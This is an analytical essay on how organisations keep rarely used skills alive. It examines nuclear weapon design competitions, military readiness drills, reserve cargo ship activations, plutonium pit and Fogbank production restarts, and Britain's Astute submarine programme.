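The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who did his fieldwork at Livermore, gave a pessimistic account of how weapons designers learn in *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (2005). In his account, the first generation of scientists invented the weapons, the second refined them over decades of testing, and the third has had to learn the trade without nuclear tests. He described training that became more elaborate while the room for new ideas shrank. If he is right, more of the same training will do little for designers, because they lack open problems to work on.

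Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, studied the replacement warhead work and concluded that the laboratories' skill had changed rather than simply vanished. He found that designers and engineers had to relearn how to negotiate with one another. In maintenance work they have little to negotiate about, because the design already exists and the engineer's job is to reproduce it. With a new design, a designer may want a feature that an engineer considers too hard to make, and they have to decide who should give way.

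The two accounts are partly about different things. Gusterson was interested in what one generation of scientists can teach the next, and Sims in what two professions can do together. MacKenzie and Spinardi described tacit knowledge mainly as the judgement of experienced individuals. Sims's finding shows that some of it exists only in how people work together, so it can fall out of use even while everyone involved is still employed and good at their own job. Training designers and engineers separately would not restore it.

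Sims's evidence favours design exercises, since designers and engineers began negotiating again once they had a design to negotiate over. But the competition took place about fifteen years after the last nuclear test, when many of the people who had designed and tested weapons were still at work, so it is much weaker evidence of how a group without veterans would manage. And because Congress stopped the programme before the prototype, nobody learned whether the designers' and engineers' compromises were good, or whether their changed skills were as good as the old ones or only felt that way to them.

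### The case for building a prototype

After the replacement warhead, the laboratories went back to studies. One study, of a warhead for a new Air Force cruise missile, ended in a decision to extend the life of the existing W80. Another lasted 120 days and included competing designs for warheads that both the Navy and the Air Force could use. In 2013 the Air Force and NNSA paused that programme for five years. Neither study went beyond computer simulation.

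Senior staff from both Los Alamos and Livermore told the National Academies committee that paper studies alone were not enough to challenge designers and maintain their skills. The committee agreed that designers have to "close the loop", which means at least getting real-world feedback on whether their design is practical and can be manufactured. A simulation cannot fully provide this feedback, because it contains only the difficulties its programmers thought to include.

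The committee also expected the number of scientists and engineers with hands-on experience of designing and testing nuclear weapons to reach zero "in the next decade or so". Someone who was 30 at the last American test, in September 1992, is now about 64, so that forecast should be coming true.

It therefore proposed a series of full design competitions, perhaps one every five years. In each, Los Alamos and Livermore would design a weapon, engineer it, build a prototype and test it without a nuclear explosion. Sandia would design new components for it in parallel, and people from the production plants and one of the armed services would take part. Everyone would understand from the start that the prototype would never enter the stockpile. In 2005 an advisory board to the Secretary of Energy had already recommended a similar cycle, with a new version of the replacement warhead started every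 five years.

The committee had in mind a "nuclear device" rather than a finished warhead. Designers would consider the conditions a weapon meets on its way to a target, but they would not expect to fly the prototype. A competition would occupy a few dozen laboratory staff, with more in the first year. The committee thought the extra cost would be small because these people should be doing similar work anyway, under science and engineering programmes that together cost about $548 million in 2015. It gave no separate estimate for a competition, so this claim is hard to check.

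Like the rebuilding at Ise, this plan makes people go through the whole job, but they also practise deciding what to build. The competitions would take place every five years, whereas Ise is rebuilt every twenty. A designer who joined a laboratory at 30 could take part in six or seven, beginning as a junior and ending as a reviewer.

The proposal is limited, however, because a non-nuclear test can show that people are able to make the device and that many of its parts work, but not that the weapon would explode as intended. During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, designers mistakenly trusted their calculations, and only a nuclear test exposed the error. To address this, the committee required a design close enough to a proven one that experts would agree they could certify it. That is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the committee's wish for a clean slate, since designers get more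 practice as they move further from what their predecessors tested but can learn less about whether they were right.

The evidence for the proposal is also weaker than the committee's confidence suggests. The committee cites one named person from each laboratory to show that senior staff agree, and both worked in organisations that would gain from more design work. Otherwise it relied on its own long experience in the field. It did not compare designers who had built prototypes with designers who had not, which would be difficult with so few people. Its argument about feedback is still convincing, because it fits what happened at Sandia and during the earlier moratorium.

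### A legal duty to practise

Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program at the end of 2015. The law requires the Secretary of Energy to "continually exercise" every capability needed to conceive, design, engineer, certify, produce and deploy nuclear weapons. Statutes rarely require exercises of this kind, and the duty is broader than anything the committee had proposed.

One objective of the programme set out in the U.S. Code's *Stockpile responsiveness program* is to transfer "knowledge, skills, and direct experience" from one generation of designers and engineers to the next. This covers generational loss as well as skill decay. Direct experience cannot literally be transferred, but a laboratory can put older and younger people on the same project while both are there, so that the younger ones gain experience of their own.

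That objective has stayed the same, but Congress changed two others in December 2025. The U.S. Code had required the programme to "periodically demonstrate" its readiness, for example through prototypes, flight tests and plans for certifying a weapon without a nuclear test. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) replaced "periodically" with "continually" and added demonstrations of integrated systems to the examples.

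The change affects only the demonstrations, which used to be periodic. The older text already required the laboratories to exercise their capabilities continually. In both versions prototypes are just an example of how to demonstrate readiness, so Congress has never required the laboratories to build a complete one and has never set an interval for doing so. A stream of smaller demonstrations might satisfy the new wording even if nobody carried a whole design from beginning to end, the practice the National Academies committee most wanted. But a laboratory that must continually show results is less likely to let several years go by between projects.

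The second change shows more clearly what Congress now wants from the programme. The programme's objective used to be to reduce the time and cost of reaching an engineering prototype and production. Now it must develop technologies that can move into a life-extension programme or a new weapon project and may make such projects faster or cheaper. The aim has shifted from getting better at the work to supplying technologies for later projects.

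The programme's budget has grown. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $69 million for fiscal year 2025 and $70 million for 2026, plus $80 million from a 2025 tax act. The request for 2027 is $174.5 million in two tables and $153.3 million in a third, where someone seems to have swapped it with a neighbouring programme's figure. Either amount is less than one per cent of the $27.4 billion that NNSA requested for weapons that year. Congress may not provide the full amount. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) noted that a House committee had approved $5.73 billion less than the agency had requested overall.

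The department describes the programme as an accelerated cycle of designing, building and testing weapon concepts. From 2027 it belongs to a larger programme, Rapid and Advanced Capabilities, whose staff plan to bring two new designs to advanced ground testing and fit them into a developmental flight test. They also plan an exercise in certifying modular designs, whose parts should be easier to change and maintain. The responsiveness programme worked with industry on the Responsive Demonstration Experiment to make flight tests cheaper and more frequent. That project is moving to another part of the larger programme, which will use the flights to test experimental payloads.

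These projects give designers the feedback from hardware that they lacked in 2015, and the flight tests go further than the National Academies committee had thought necessary. It is harder to tell how much skill people gain from them, because the department reports designs, tests and flights but not how many new designers have worked on a complete project or whether the work improved their skills.

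Independent evaluations of the programme are hard to find. GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the wider question of whether NNSA knows which capabilities it needs. It found that the agency's offices had made four efforts to identify and assess them but had not produced a complete assessment. Three of those efforts were made in response to different instructions from Congress and did not cover every element of a capability, such as knowledge. Without a full list of the capabilities it has to preserve, the agency will struggle to show that its exercises preserve them.

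If the laboratories perform well in the 2030s, it may be impossible to tell how much the years of designing without producing contributed, because young designers now have real projects to learn on as well. These projects probably teach them more than exercises can. NNSA's administrator, Williams (2026), told Congress that the W93, a new warhead for submarine missiles, was on course for production from the mid-2030s, and that the W87-1, a modified warhead, would reach first production in the early 2030s. The plants are also restarting the manufacture of components.

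### Pressure for new weapons

Critics of these exercises object that designers who build prototypes of new weapons for practice will create pressure to produce the weapons. Congress cancelled the Reliable Replacement Warhead amid complaints that it was unnecessary and would damage American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Its designers meant the warhead to enter service, so that programme was not purely an exercise. But the National Academies committee expected the same complaint about its own proposal. Other countries might see that the United States was keeping itself able to produce new weapons quickly, and do the same.

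The committee's main reply was that the prototypes would stay out of the stockpile. It added that the country needs designers for other reasons, such as understanding foreign weapons programmes and finding the best way to fix faults in existing warheads. Congress had already authorised the laboratories to design and build nuclear weapon prototypes for one of these purposes, to improve intelligence estimates of what other countries were doing. Kusnezov was more cautious when Physics Today asked him about the proposal, saying that the decisions were not entirely up to NNSA because its work involves both science and policy.

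Later events make the objection look stronger. In the same section of the December 2025 law that amended the responsiveness programme, the U.S. Congress created a second programme to develop new or modified weapons that meet military requirements, aiming to finish the first production unit within five years of starting a project. NNSA had set up a Rapid Capabilities Team earlier that year. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Rapid Capabilities*, the team wants to cut the time needed to field a new weapon from ten years to between three and five, and is assessing several new concepts with the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself.

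The responsiveness programme is now the part of the budget that supports that team most directly. The Department of Energy still excludes producing, deploying and acquiring stockpile weapons from the programme's work, but the larger programme it belongs to exists to deliver tested concepts that others can then acquire. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, reports that the larger programme's budget would rise from $305 million to $499 million, and finds hints of three new weapon designs in a separate budget line. The Congressional Research Service also lists a provision in a pending defence bill that would authorise up to two new or modified weapons.

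The exercises did not necessarily cause the demand for new weapons. American officials point to Russia and China, which are modernising their forces, and Congress might have wanted new warheads even if nobody had practised designing them. But the exercises made it easier to act on that demand, because a team, a budget and some half-developed concepts already existed. The promise that a prototype will never enter service depends on current policy, and Congress brought the exercises closer to production with only a few changes of wording.

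People who want disarmament to last, as Ritchie does, may not want the skill preserved at all, so a better-run competition would not meet their objection. Those who accept the need for the skill still have reason to keep the exercise separate from procurement, but this is difficult because designers work hardest on problems that somebody cares about. Building prototypes of foreign weapons may be the best compromise, since intelligence agencies have a real use for them and the American armed forces are unlikely to ask for them.

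## The case for frequent drills, as in armed forces

Drills suit most rare duties in the armed forces because these duties are easier to define than a good weapons design, and people can repeat them cheaply and often. A soldier may never meet poison gas, but the Army knows how a gas mask should fit. A reserve cargo ship may spend years tied to a pier, but the Navy knows what the ship must do before it can load tanks. Weapons designers find it harder to practise because nobody can say in advance exactly what a good design looks like.

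An American commander breaks the missions a unit might receive into tasks, first for the whole unit and then for small teams and individual soldiers. Each task has conditions and a standard. For example, a soldier carrying a gas mask must have it on, cleared and sealed within nine seconds of the alarm. An instructor times each attempt and passes or fails it. Soldiers who fail try again, and everyone repeats the task at intervals that should depend on how quickly people forget it.

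Because the standard is written down, a sergeant who has never faced gas can train recruits, who will probably never face it either. But a soldier who passes every item on the list may still be unable to combine those skills in battle. Exercises against an opposing force are meant to teach this. At the National Training Center, in California's Mojave Desert, a visiting brigade fights a resident force that knows the ground and tries to win. Lasers on the weapons register hits, and outside observers follow the brigade. Its commander has to decide where to send the tanks while reports are late or wrong. This trains judgement and coordination, but there is no single right response to time, so the assessment depends much more on the observers' opinions.

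A no-notice activation teaches people less than a drill does. It mainly tests whether the crew answer the phone and the engine starts. But a unit with excellent drill scores can still fail an activation if half its people have moved away. MarineLink's *RRF Ship Completes Readiness Activation Exercise* (2003) describes the "turbo activations" of American reserve ships, which are ordered without warning. A ship that normally has 4, 5, 10 or 20 days to get ready must take on a full crew and make its quarters habitable.

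### Talking over what happened

After an exercise, and often during pauses in it, the participants hold an *after-action review*, a discussion format that the US Army developed in the 1970s. A facilitator, usually one of the observers, asks what the unit meant to do, what happened, why the two differed, and what people will do differently next time. The facilitator is supposed to ask questions rather than lecture, because the private who saw the enemy first may know something the colonel doesn't. Then, if there is time, the unit repeats the part that went wrong.

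A review can also pass on some tacit knowledge. When a veteran explains why she halted a convoy before anything was visibly wrong, newcomers learn what she had noticed, much as young weapons designers learned from their seniors.

Reviews after an exercise work only if people admit their mistakes. Army guidance therefore tells leaders not to use the review for grading, since a captain who expects to be marked down for each error she admits will admit fewer. But the Army also needs honest grades to decide which units it can send to war. It often wants both a candid review and a grade from the same exercise, and the grades tend to be less reliable when units grade themselves.

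### Thirty-three ships in September 2019

In September 2019, US Transportation Command, which moves American forces and their cargo, activated 33 of the 61 cargo ships that the government kept in reserve. In a distant war, these ships would carry much of the Army's heavy equipment. The Maritime Administration, a civilian agency, held 46 of the 61, according to the shipping news site gCaptain, and the Navy's Military Sealift Command held the other 15. Each ship was meant to sail for its loading port within five days of the order.

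Activations before the September exercise had been a weaker test. A month before it, Martin and Yardley (2019), in *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness*, found that some ships had been activated several times and others rarely or never, and that an activation did not reflect what a ship and its crew would have to do on a mission. They recommended activating several ships together, keeping them at sea for several days, and giving every ship a turn. The September exercise activated many ships together but left out nearly half the fleet.

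The results were poor. When the order came, 22 of the 61 ships were unavailable, although gCaptain noted that testimony that spring had put the number at 13. That left 63.9% of the fleet available, against the officials' goal of 85%. Of the 33 ships called, 27 (81.8%) were ready for sea, and 21 of those (77.8%) achieved what officials called qualitative mission success. Officials multiplied the three percentages to get a cumulative success rate of 40.7%.

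Of the 33 ships called, 27 succeeded, or 82%, which was close to the fleet's goal. But the largest loss came before the exercise began, because 22 other ships were not available to call. An activation that draws only on ships that seem ready will always overstate the fleet's readiness unless the unavailable ships are counted too.

At sea, the reported failures were mechanical. None of the largest roll-on/roll-off ships, which carry vehicles, completed its run at operational speed. The Fisher, which had sheared bolts under a turbocharger, could not exceed 18 knots, and high water temperatures in the engine limited the Benavidez to 16.4 knots. Two of the Mendonca's main engines failed to share their load properly, which was reason to doubt that the ship should cross an ocean.

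In a real war, commanders might well have sent the Fisher anyway and accepted a late arrival, so 40.7% may understate how much cargo would have got through. But the exercise was much easier than a war, because nobody attacked the ships and the crews did not have to stay on board for months.

The length of time at sea matters because the United States is short of merchant mariners. A government working group estimated in 2017 that it would need about 1,800 more to sustain a long operation. Martin and Yardley thought there might be enough mariners to start the ships, but that the first crews could wait a long time for relief. The ships in the 2019 exercise had crews, including engineers for the old steam-powered ships, but the exercise could not show who would replace them, Defense News reported. Steam engines have almost disappeared from commercial shipping, so steam engineers have fewer and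 fewer chances to keep their certificates current.

The next large activation, in August 2021, involved 18 of 54 ships and so put less strain on the supply of mariners. Published results for that exercise and later ones are hard to find. In March 2026 the head of Transportation Command, General Reed (2026), in *Statement of General Randall Reed*, told senators that the command's training, exercises and wargames were "achieving a level of mastery". The Maritime Administrator, Carmel (2026), sounded less satisfied in June, when he told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Captain Stephen M. Carmel* that the country still had to work towards a reserve fleet that could reliably carry out a large surge "under realistic operating conditions". He wanted to reduce the stress that activations put on mariners, but he also thought a full test of the transport system, last held many years ago, could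 produce useful data.

A real call-up provides some evidence. Forty reserve ships carried cargo for the 2003 invasion of Iraq with an operational reliability of 98%, MarineLink reported, and the Maritime Administrator at the time said that "success like that comes with practice". He may have been right, but he was announcing another exercise. His figure also seems to measure how well the ships ran once in service, not how many were ready on time. A better test would compare ships that had been activated several times with ships that had never been activated. For crews, even a good record may be a poor guide. A Maritime Administration paper, *Summary of Available Historical Revealed Data from Past Major Mariner Mobilizations*, warns that past call-ups cannot show whether today's mariners would agree to serve, because the pool of mariners has changed so much.

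### Ready in about six weeks

The Army National Guard allows a more direct comparison of what a unit reported in peacetime with what it turned out to need. Most Guard soldiers train part-time, for one weekend a month and about two weeks a year. The Army had assigned certain Guard brigades to complete its active divisions in wartime, an arrangement called roundout. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Army mobilised three of these brigades. They were still training when the war ended, as GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) describes, and active brigades went in place of roundout units.

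Before mobilisation, the brigades' readiness reports had included an estimate of the days of training needed. Senior Army headquarters then assessed the brigades and revised the plans to 91 to 135 days, more than three times the original figures, according to GAO, so the original estimates must have been below about six weeks.

One of the three, the 48th Infantry Brigade, had been to the National Training Center as recently as July 1990. It still needed a 91-day programme in battle staff work, vehicle crew skills and basic soldiering, as well as another visit to the centre. Many of the skills that simple drills are supposed to maintain were not good enough, even though the brigade had recently been through one of the Army's most realistic exercises.

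GAO's *National Guard* (1998) found that the original training plans were based on unreliable readiness ratings. The active Army officials responsible for training the brigades doubted the ratings even after the brigades had revised them, but the active Army had some interest in showing that part-timers could not replace it. Because the brigades never fought, nobody can check whether they needed the extra weeks.

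But other evidence supports the officials. GAO's *Army Training* (1992) compared the Guard brigades with the active ones that went instead, on such things as gunnery, leadership courses and the share of soldiers qualified for their jobs. The active brigades did better on almost every objective measure. This shows that the gap in training was real, though it doesn't prove that the active brigades fought better than the Guard brigades would have.

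GAO's *Army Training* (1991), published while the three brigades were still training, found that evaluations of active as well as Guard units were not always reliable.

National Guard brigades remained optimistic about their readiness even after the Gulf War and several critical reports. GAO's *Army National Guard* found that by 2000, brigades were estimating they could be ready with 42 days of training or less, although the Gulf War and a 1996 RAND study suggested they would need 70 to 80. Some brigade officials said they felt pressure to report 42 days or fewer because a higher number would mean a low rating. The system still relied mainly on commanders' opinions and did not require objective criteria.

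An exercise can therefore reveal a good deal about real performance even when the official rating does not. The trainers saw the brigades' weaknesses when they assessed them, and could act on what they saw. The commanders' ratings of themselves, which could count against them, were a much worse guide to performance.

### Plans that reassure

Sceptics think this is how most exercises work. If a unit knows the date, it can repair its vehicles and rehearse for that week, so the exercise doesn't show what it could do without preparation. The organisers may have spent years on a new plan and want to see it succeed. The people who report the result are also often responsible for it. In 2020, for example, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) found that Military Sealift Command had not accurately reported the readiness of its 15 reserve ships. DoD OIG also found that the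 command had accepted the Maritime Administration's reports on other ships without checking them, while the department spent $477.8 million over three years on maintaining and repairing 35 of those ships.

The sociologist Lee Clarke offers a broader explanation in *Mission Improbable*. He studied plans for disasters such as large oil spills and concluded that many had no chance of working. Organisations kept these "fantasy documents", as he calls them, because they gave the public and the organisations themselves a sense of order and control. Clarke wrote for the University of Chicago Press that the idea came to him in Alaska. In the public library at Valdez, where the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline ends, he discovered that the town had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. Before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in the nearby sound in 1989, the oil companies had plans for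 cleaning up spills there, but Clarke found them unrealistic.

Clarke was writing about plans, but an exercise can become a fantasy document too if nobody is allowed to fail, even though making people try out the plan ought to solve the problem. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, extends the argument to the reports that follow a disaster. He argues that officials often produce lists of lessons to prove that somebody has done something, and that it is difficult to test later whether anyone learned them. The same could happen to an after-action review once it passes from the people who took part to headquarters as a report.

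A famous dispute over scripting concerns Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that US Joint Forces Command held in 2002 to test new ways of fighting. The general in charge, William Kernan, promised "free play" and said the opposing force could win. That force, under the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, defeated a simulated American naval group in ten minutes, partly by attacking from commercial ships, according to the National Security Archive (2024). The organisers then brought the sunken ships back and restricted what Van Riper could do. He complained that the contest had become "a scripted exercise", as quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008).

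The organisers had a reasonable case for starting again as far as training was concerned, because real troops were waiting to practise the later stages and would have learned little if the exercise had ended on the first morning. But once the organisers had limited the enemy's choices, the exercise lost most of its value as a test of whether the new methods would beat a clever enemy. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* notes that the command accepted in its own review that it had constrained free play so that the American side would win.

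### Surprise, outside scoring and published failures

Defenders of exercises can answer most of these complaints by running the exercises differently. If participants know the date in advance, for example, organizers can hold the drill without notice. Surprise drills are also disruptive, particularly when the participants have other jobs. Merchant mariners are civilians who can turn down a reserve ship, so if activations become too much of a nuisance, some may leave the trade. An exercise meant to protect the skill would then add to generational loss. Carmel's wish to spare the mariners is therefore reasonable, though he would also learn less about his ships if he activated them less often.

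Judging by the Guard brigades, outside scoring is probably the most useful change. The scorer needs to know the work well and have nothing to gain from a particular result. Some authority over the official rating also helps. Outside observers had seen the 48th at the National Training Center a few months before mobilisation, but the brigade still requested far too little training in its readiness report.

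Publishing failures makes it harder for an organisation to forget them. Nifty Nugget, the 1978 exercise that Carmel mentioned to Congress as a model, simulated a rapid mobilisation for a war in Europe. It went so badly that the Pentagon set up a joint agency the following year to coordinate deployments. Secrecy slows such correction. Nate Jones, then at the National Security Archive, asked for the postmortem on Millennium Challenge in 2013, but it became news only in 2024, more than two decades after the exercise. Armed forces have good reason to keep some results secret, because a list of ships that cannot sail is useful to an enemy.

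The 2019 activation worked as a test, but nobody had set aside enough money and ships to act on the result. In 2018 the Navy had told Congress that it would extend the lives of 31 reserve ships, buy about 26 used ones and build new ones. By February 2025 it had extended six, bought seven and started building none, according to DoD OIG's *Evaluation of U.S. Navy Efforts to Recapitalize Surge Sealift Vessels* (2025). Officials said that life extensions were increasingly expensive and didn't usually make a ship readier. Congress had capped purchases of foreign-built ships at ten, and the Navy had ended its programme for new ones because of the cost. The inspector general recommended reviewing the strategy every year, but the Navy disagreed.

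### Drills need a school

Even an honest, well-funded drill mostly refreshes people who already have the skill. The 48th Brigade could plan to recover in 91 days because the active Army still had experienced tank crews, instructors and a training centre. If the whole Army had given up tank warfare a generation earlier, the brigade would have had manuals and standards but few people who could explain them.

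Reserve ships depend on teachers in the same way. An activation gives qualified engineers some practice, but training a new one takes years of study and time at sea, and without that training the activations would soon run out of people. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that 549 students graduated from the six state maritime academies in fiscal year 2025 with licences for ships of any size, compared with 718 in 2022. It attributes the fall to the pandemic and expects numbers to recover by 2027. The government also lends the academies training ships, on which more than two-thirds of American mariners with such licences have trained, and is replacing the old ones with ships that each carry 600 cadets.

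Drill scores can hide a shortage of newly trained people for a long time. If the same veterans come back every year, a crew may keep passing until several of them retire at once. An organisation that relies on drills should record whether the crew met the standard, who took part, how old they are and how many learned the job recently.

It may already be too late for drills to save steam engineering, because young engineers have almost no commercial steamships to learn on. The armed forces are partly avoiding the problem by retiring their steamships. Reed told the Senate that fourteen reserve ships were retired in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, including all eight of the steam-driven Fast Sealift Ships. Retiring the ships is sensible if newer ones can do the same job, but it wouldn't help an organisation that had to keep the old skill.

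Other mariners get the necessary experience on ordinary commercial voyages. The government pays shipping companies to keep up to 60 vessels under the American flag, which supports more than 7,400 maritime jobs. Carmel asked for $400.5 million for this in 2027. He said the owners would probably move the ships to foreign flags without the subsidy, and warned that the ships are running short of cargo.

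## The case for never letting the real work stop

The shipping subsidy keeps mariners skilled by keeping them at work. Some engineers and officials want to do the same for nuclear weapons and submarines by keeping a little real production going even in years when nobody needs the product. They argue that a customer who has to depend on the product will probably notice faults that an exercise would miss.

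RAND, an American research organisation, made this case for submarines in a 2011 study for Britain's Ministry of Defence. When navies ordered new classes frequently, engineers moved from one design to the next, and junior engineers became leaders on later programmes. Now submarines last longer and budgets are tighter, so engineers may wait many years for a new design. A 2012 article from the U.S. Naval Institute treats such gaps as inevitable and recommends that each programme document its lessons for the next. Documentation is much cheaper than continuous production, but it passes on only what people manage to write down.

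Restarts tend to go badly. Advocates of continuous work would expect the main reason to be that people no longer know how to do the job, but that is harder to establish. An organisation that stops production usually also loses buildings, suppliers, safety approvals and funding, and it would need those back even if all its old employees returned.

### Making plutonium cores again

The core of a thermonuclear weapon is a piece of plutonium called a pit. The United States made pits in large numbers at Rocky Flats, near Denver, until 1989, when the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant over environmental crimes. The government later demolished the plant. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, officials proposed replacement plants but built none, partly because the old pits had proved so durable.

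Los Alamos took over on a small scale. In April 2003 it delivered a pit called QUAL-1, and its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* announced that the laboratory had restored the country's ability to manufacture nuclear weapons. But in 2011 staff mishandled plutonium rods during a photo shoot, which *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) describes as a near-miss. Safety officers whose job was to prevent an accidental chain reaction resigned, and the plutonium facility shut down for several years. Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* dates the main pause from June 2013. Even after the laboratory announced a full restart, it had completed only exercises and dry runs of its most important tasks.

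In October 2024 Los Alamos produced its first warhead-ready pit in more than a decade, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Explosive Cores for Nuclear Weapons Unnecessary, Scientists Say* (2025). The law had required at least ten in the fiscal year that ended that September, so the laboratory must have missed the target. When The Washington Times (2025) asked about the legal quotas, which rise to 30 for fiscal 2026, an NNSA spokesman said the answer was classified. In April 2026 the energy secretary told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" production (Salem, *EnergySec*, 2026).

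Since 2018 NNSA has planned much larger production, with 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River, in South Carolina. Liang (2026), in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, reports that the new plant should be complete in September 2035 and cost more than $22 billion, and that a senior NNSA official has told Los Alamos to reach 60 pits a year by the end of 2028. NNSA has since used $25 billion as a "budgetary placeholder" for Savannah River, according to Arms Control Today's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026). GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) found that NNSA had no comprehensive schedule or cost estimate for the whole effort. As of April 2026 NNSA still had no life-cycle cost estimate that met GAO's standards.

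There is little public evidence that lost skill caused most of this delay. The country had no large plant, and safety problems closed the small one for years. Los Alamos had trouble buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which people handle radioactive items. It also put its resources into finishing the first pit for the W87-1 warhead, which delayed the equipment needed to make 30 pits a year. Across NNSA's large construction projects, GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) often traced overruns to contractors' poor project management, weak vendors and higher equipment prices. An agency that seldom builds may also lose its skill at managing nuclear construction, but steadily making pits in an existing plant would not have preserved that skill.

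The United States also probably didn't need the pits it didn't make. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded that most pits should last at least a hundred years, and those in the stockpile are now 37 to 48 years old. Its latest study, from 2025, again found that plutonium ages slowly and poses no imminent risk to the stockpile, though it still recommended restoring the capacity to make pits. Spaulding and Asplund cite these findings in arguing against the accelerated programme. The findings also seem to weaken the case for continuous production since 1989. It would have spared the country a difficult restart, but it would have meant running an expensive, hazardous plant for 35 years to make cores that mostly had no immediate use.

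A large stock of finished material can delay the consequences of stopping production. In November 2026, the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* announced that the Y-12 plant in Tennessee could again make an alloy for warheads, which the weapons programme had been taking from old stock for two decades. The stock gave the plant time to restart production, but until a stock runs low, it also removes the pressure to keep people in practice.

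### Relearning Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the Navy's W76 warhead. Y-12 made it in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled the production facility in the 1990s, leaving only a small pilot plant. When NNSA began preparing to refurbish the W76 in 2000, it listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009).

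NNSA therefore made a sensible plan to open a new facility in March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process before production had to start. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant and look for a substitute that was easier to make.

Little of this happened on time. The facility opened about a year late because the schedule had no slack and NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. NNSA imposed stricter rules late in the project, so the contractor had to install equipment that could withstand earthquakes and bad weather. The manager of the W76 programme could not settle the dispute because the people building the facility did not report to him. Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. After work resumed in 2004, staff discovered that certain techniques greatly affected quality, but they did less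 work there than NNSA had planned.

NNSA had dropped the substitute almost at once, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record of successful nuclear tests and partly because the agency was confident it could repeat what it had done before. NNSA had warned against that assumption in its review of an earlier refurbishment.

In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, which delayed the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008. The delay cost $69 million, including $22 million to fix Fogbank and $23 million to revive the search for a substitute. The other $24 million, slightly more than the cost of fixing Fogbank, kept the Pantex plant in Texas on standby for the year, partly to maintain the skills of the technicians waiting to assemble the warheads.

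The engineers struggled for months to understand why their material did not match the original. MSDN Magazine (2016), a publication for programmers that used the case as a lesson about old software, explains that modern ingredients were cleaner than those of the 1980s, and that the difference mattered. The Polaris motors had a similar problem, in which apparently identical materials had changed. But this isn't quite a case of forgotten skill. Workers in the 1980s had little reason to record an effect of ingredients they had always used, and they may not have known about it, so bringing those workers out of retirement might not have helped much. Continuous production would not have stopped the ingredients from changing, but it would probably have exposed the change sooner, while the plant had good batches to compare with bad ones.

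NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said that it had to recreate a whole production capacity from scratch, that retirements had complicated the job, and that the new material was at least as good as the old. The agency was defending its reputation, but its explanation is similar to GAO's. Both involve a missing plant and missing people, and they differ mainly over whether to call the result lost knowledge.

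The dates help to separate the effect of the lost skill from that of the late building. GAO pointed out that the facility's late opening matched the programme's delay almost exactly. The facility opened in about March 2006, and NNSA later said that it had been producing Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. Relearning therefore took roughly two years, as the agency had originally estimated. The lost skill made those two years necessary, but if the building had been ready on time, the Navy might never have noticed.

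Both sides in the argument over new weapons cited the episode. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* says that supporters of the Reliable Replacement Warhead used Fogbank as proof that the country could not keep refurbishing old designs. But the group, which favours disarmament, concluded from the eventual success that NNSA could make the material once it gave the job enough attention. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also objected when a newspaper presented the delay as evidence of eroding expertise. These critics are right that poor management caused most of the year-long delay, but even with good management, NNSA would have had to relearn how to make the material.

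### Britain's Astute submarines

Astute was the first of a new class of British nuclear-powered attack submarines. The Ministry of Defence signed a £2.4 billion contract for three of them in March 1997. By 2009 the estimated cost was £1.35 billion, or 53%, above the original contract price, and Astute was 57 months late. It joined the Royal Navy in August 2010, before it had finished its trials.

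British engineers had designed the previous class, Vanguard, almost twenty years earlier. Employment at the shipyard in Barrow, which builds Britain's nuclear submarines, had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard had filled the gap between submarine classes by building surface ships. This kept some people in work but did little for their submarine skills, because a fairly simple surface ship has none of a submarine's densely packed machinery. When the Astute contract arrived, the yard needed its remaining designers for both the surface ships and the new submarines.

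The yard had lost some tacit knowledge. Barrow's craftsmen used to work from sparse drawings, relying on experience to decide how to build each part. By the time of Astute, many of them had gone. The new design software eventually produced drawings with detailed instructions, but the remaining workers were not used to following them, which caused more confusion. The yard was also out of practice at testing. It had not tested and commissioned any nuclear submarine for about ten years, or the first of a new class for about seventeen. Three months after Astute's launch in 2007, an oil pump failed and damaged the bearings of two turbine generators.

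In 2003 the ministry asked for help from Electric Boat, an American company that designs and builds nuclear submarines. About a hundred of its designers and managers joined the work, a dozen of them at Barrow and the rest from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard newer methods of construction, and one of them eventually became the project director. Progress improved, which is good evidence that Barrow had been short of expertise. Britain could get that expertise from a country that had kept designing submarines, but few people outside Y-12 could have offered similar help with Fogbank.

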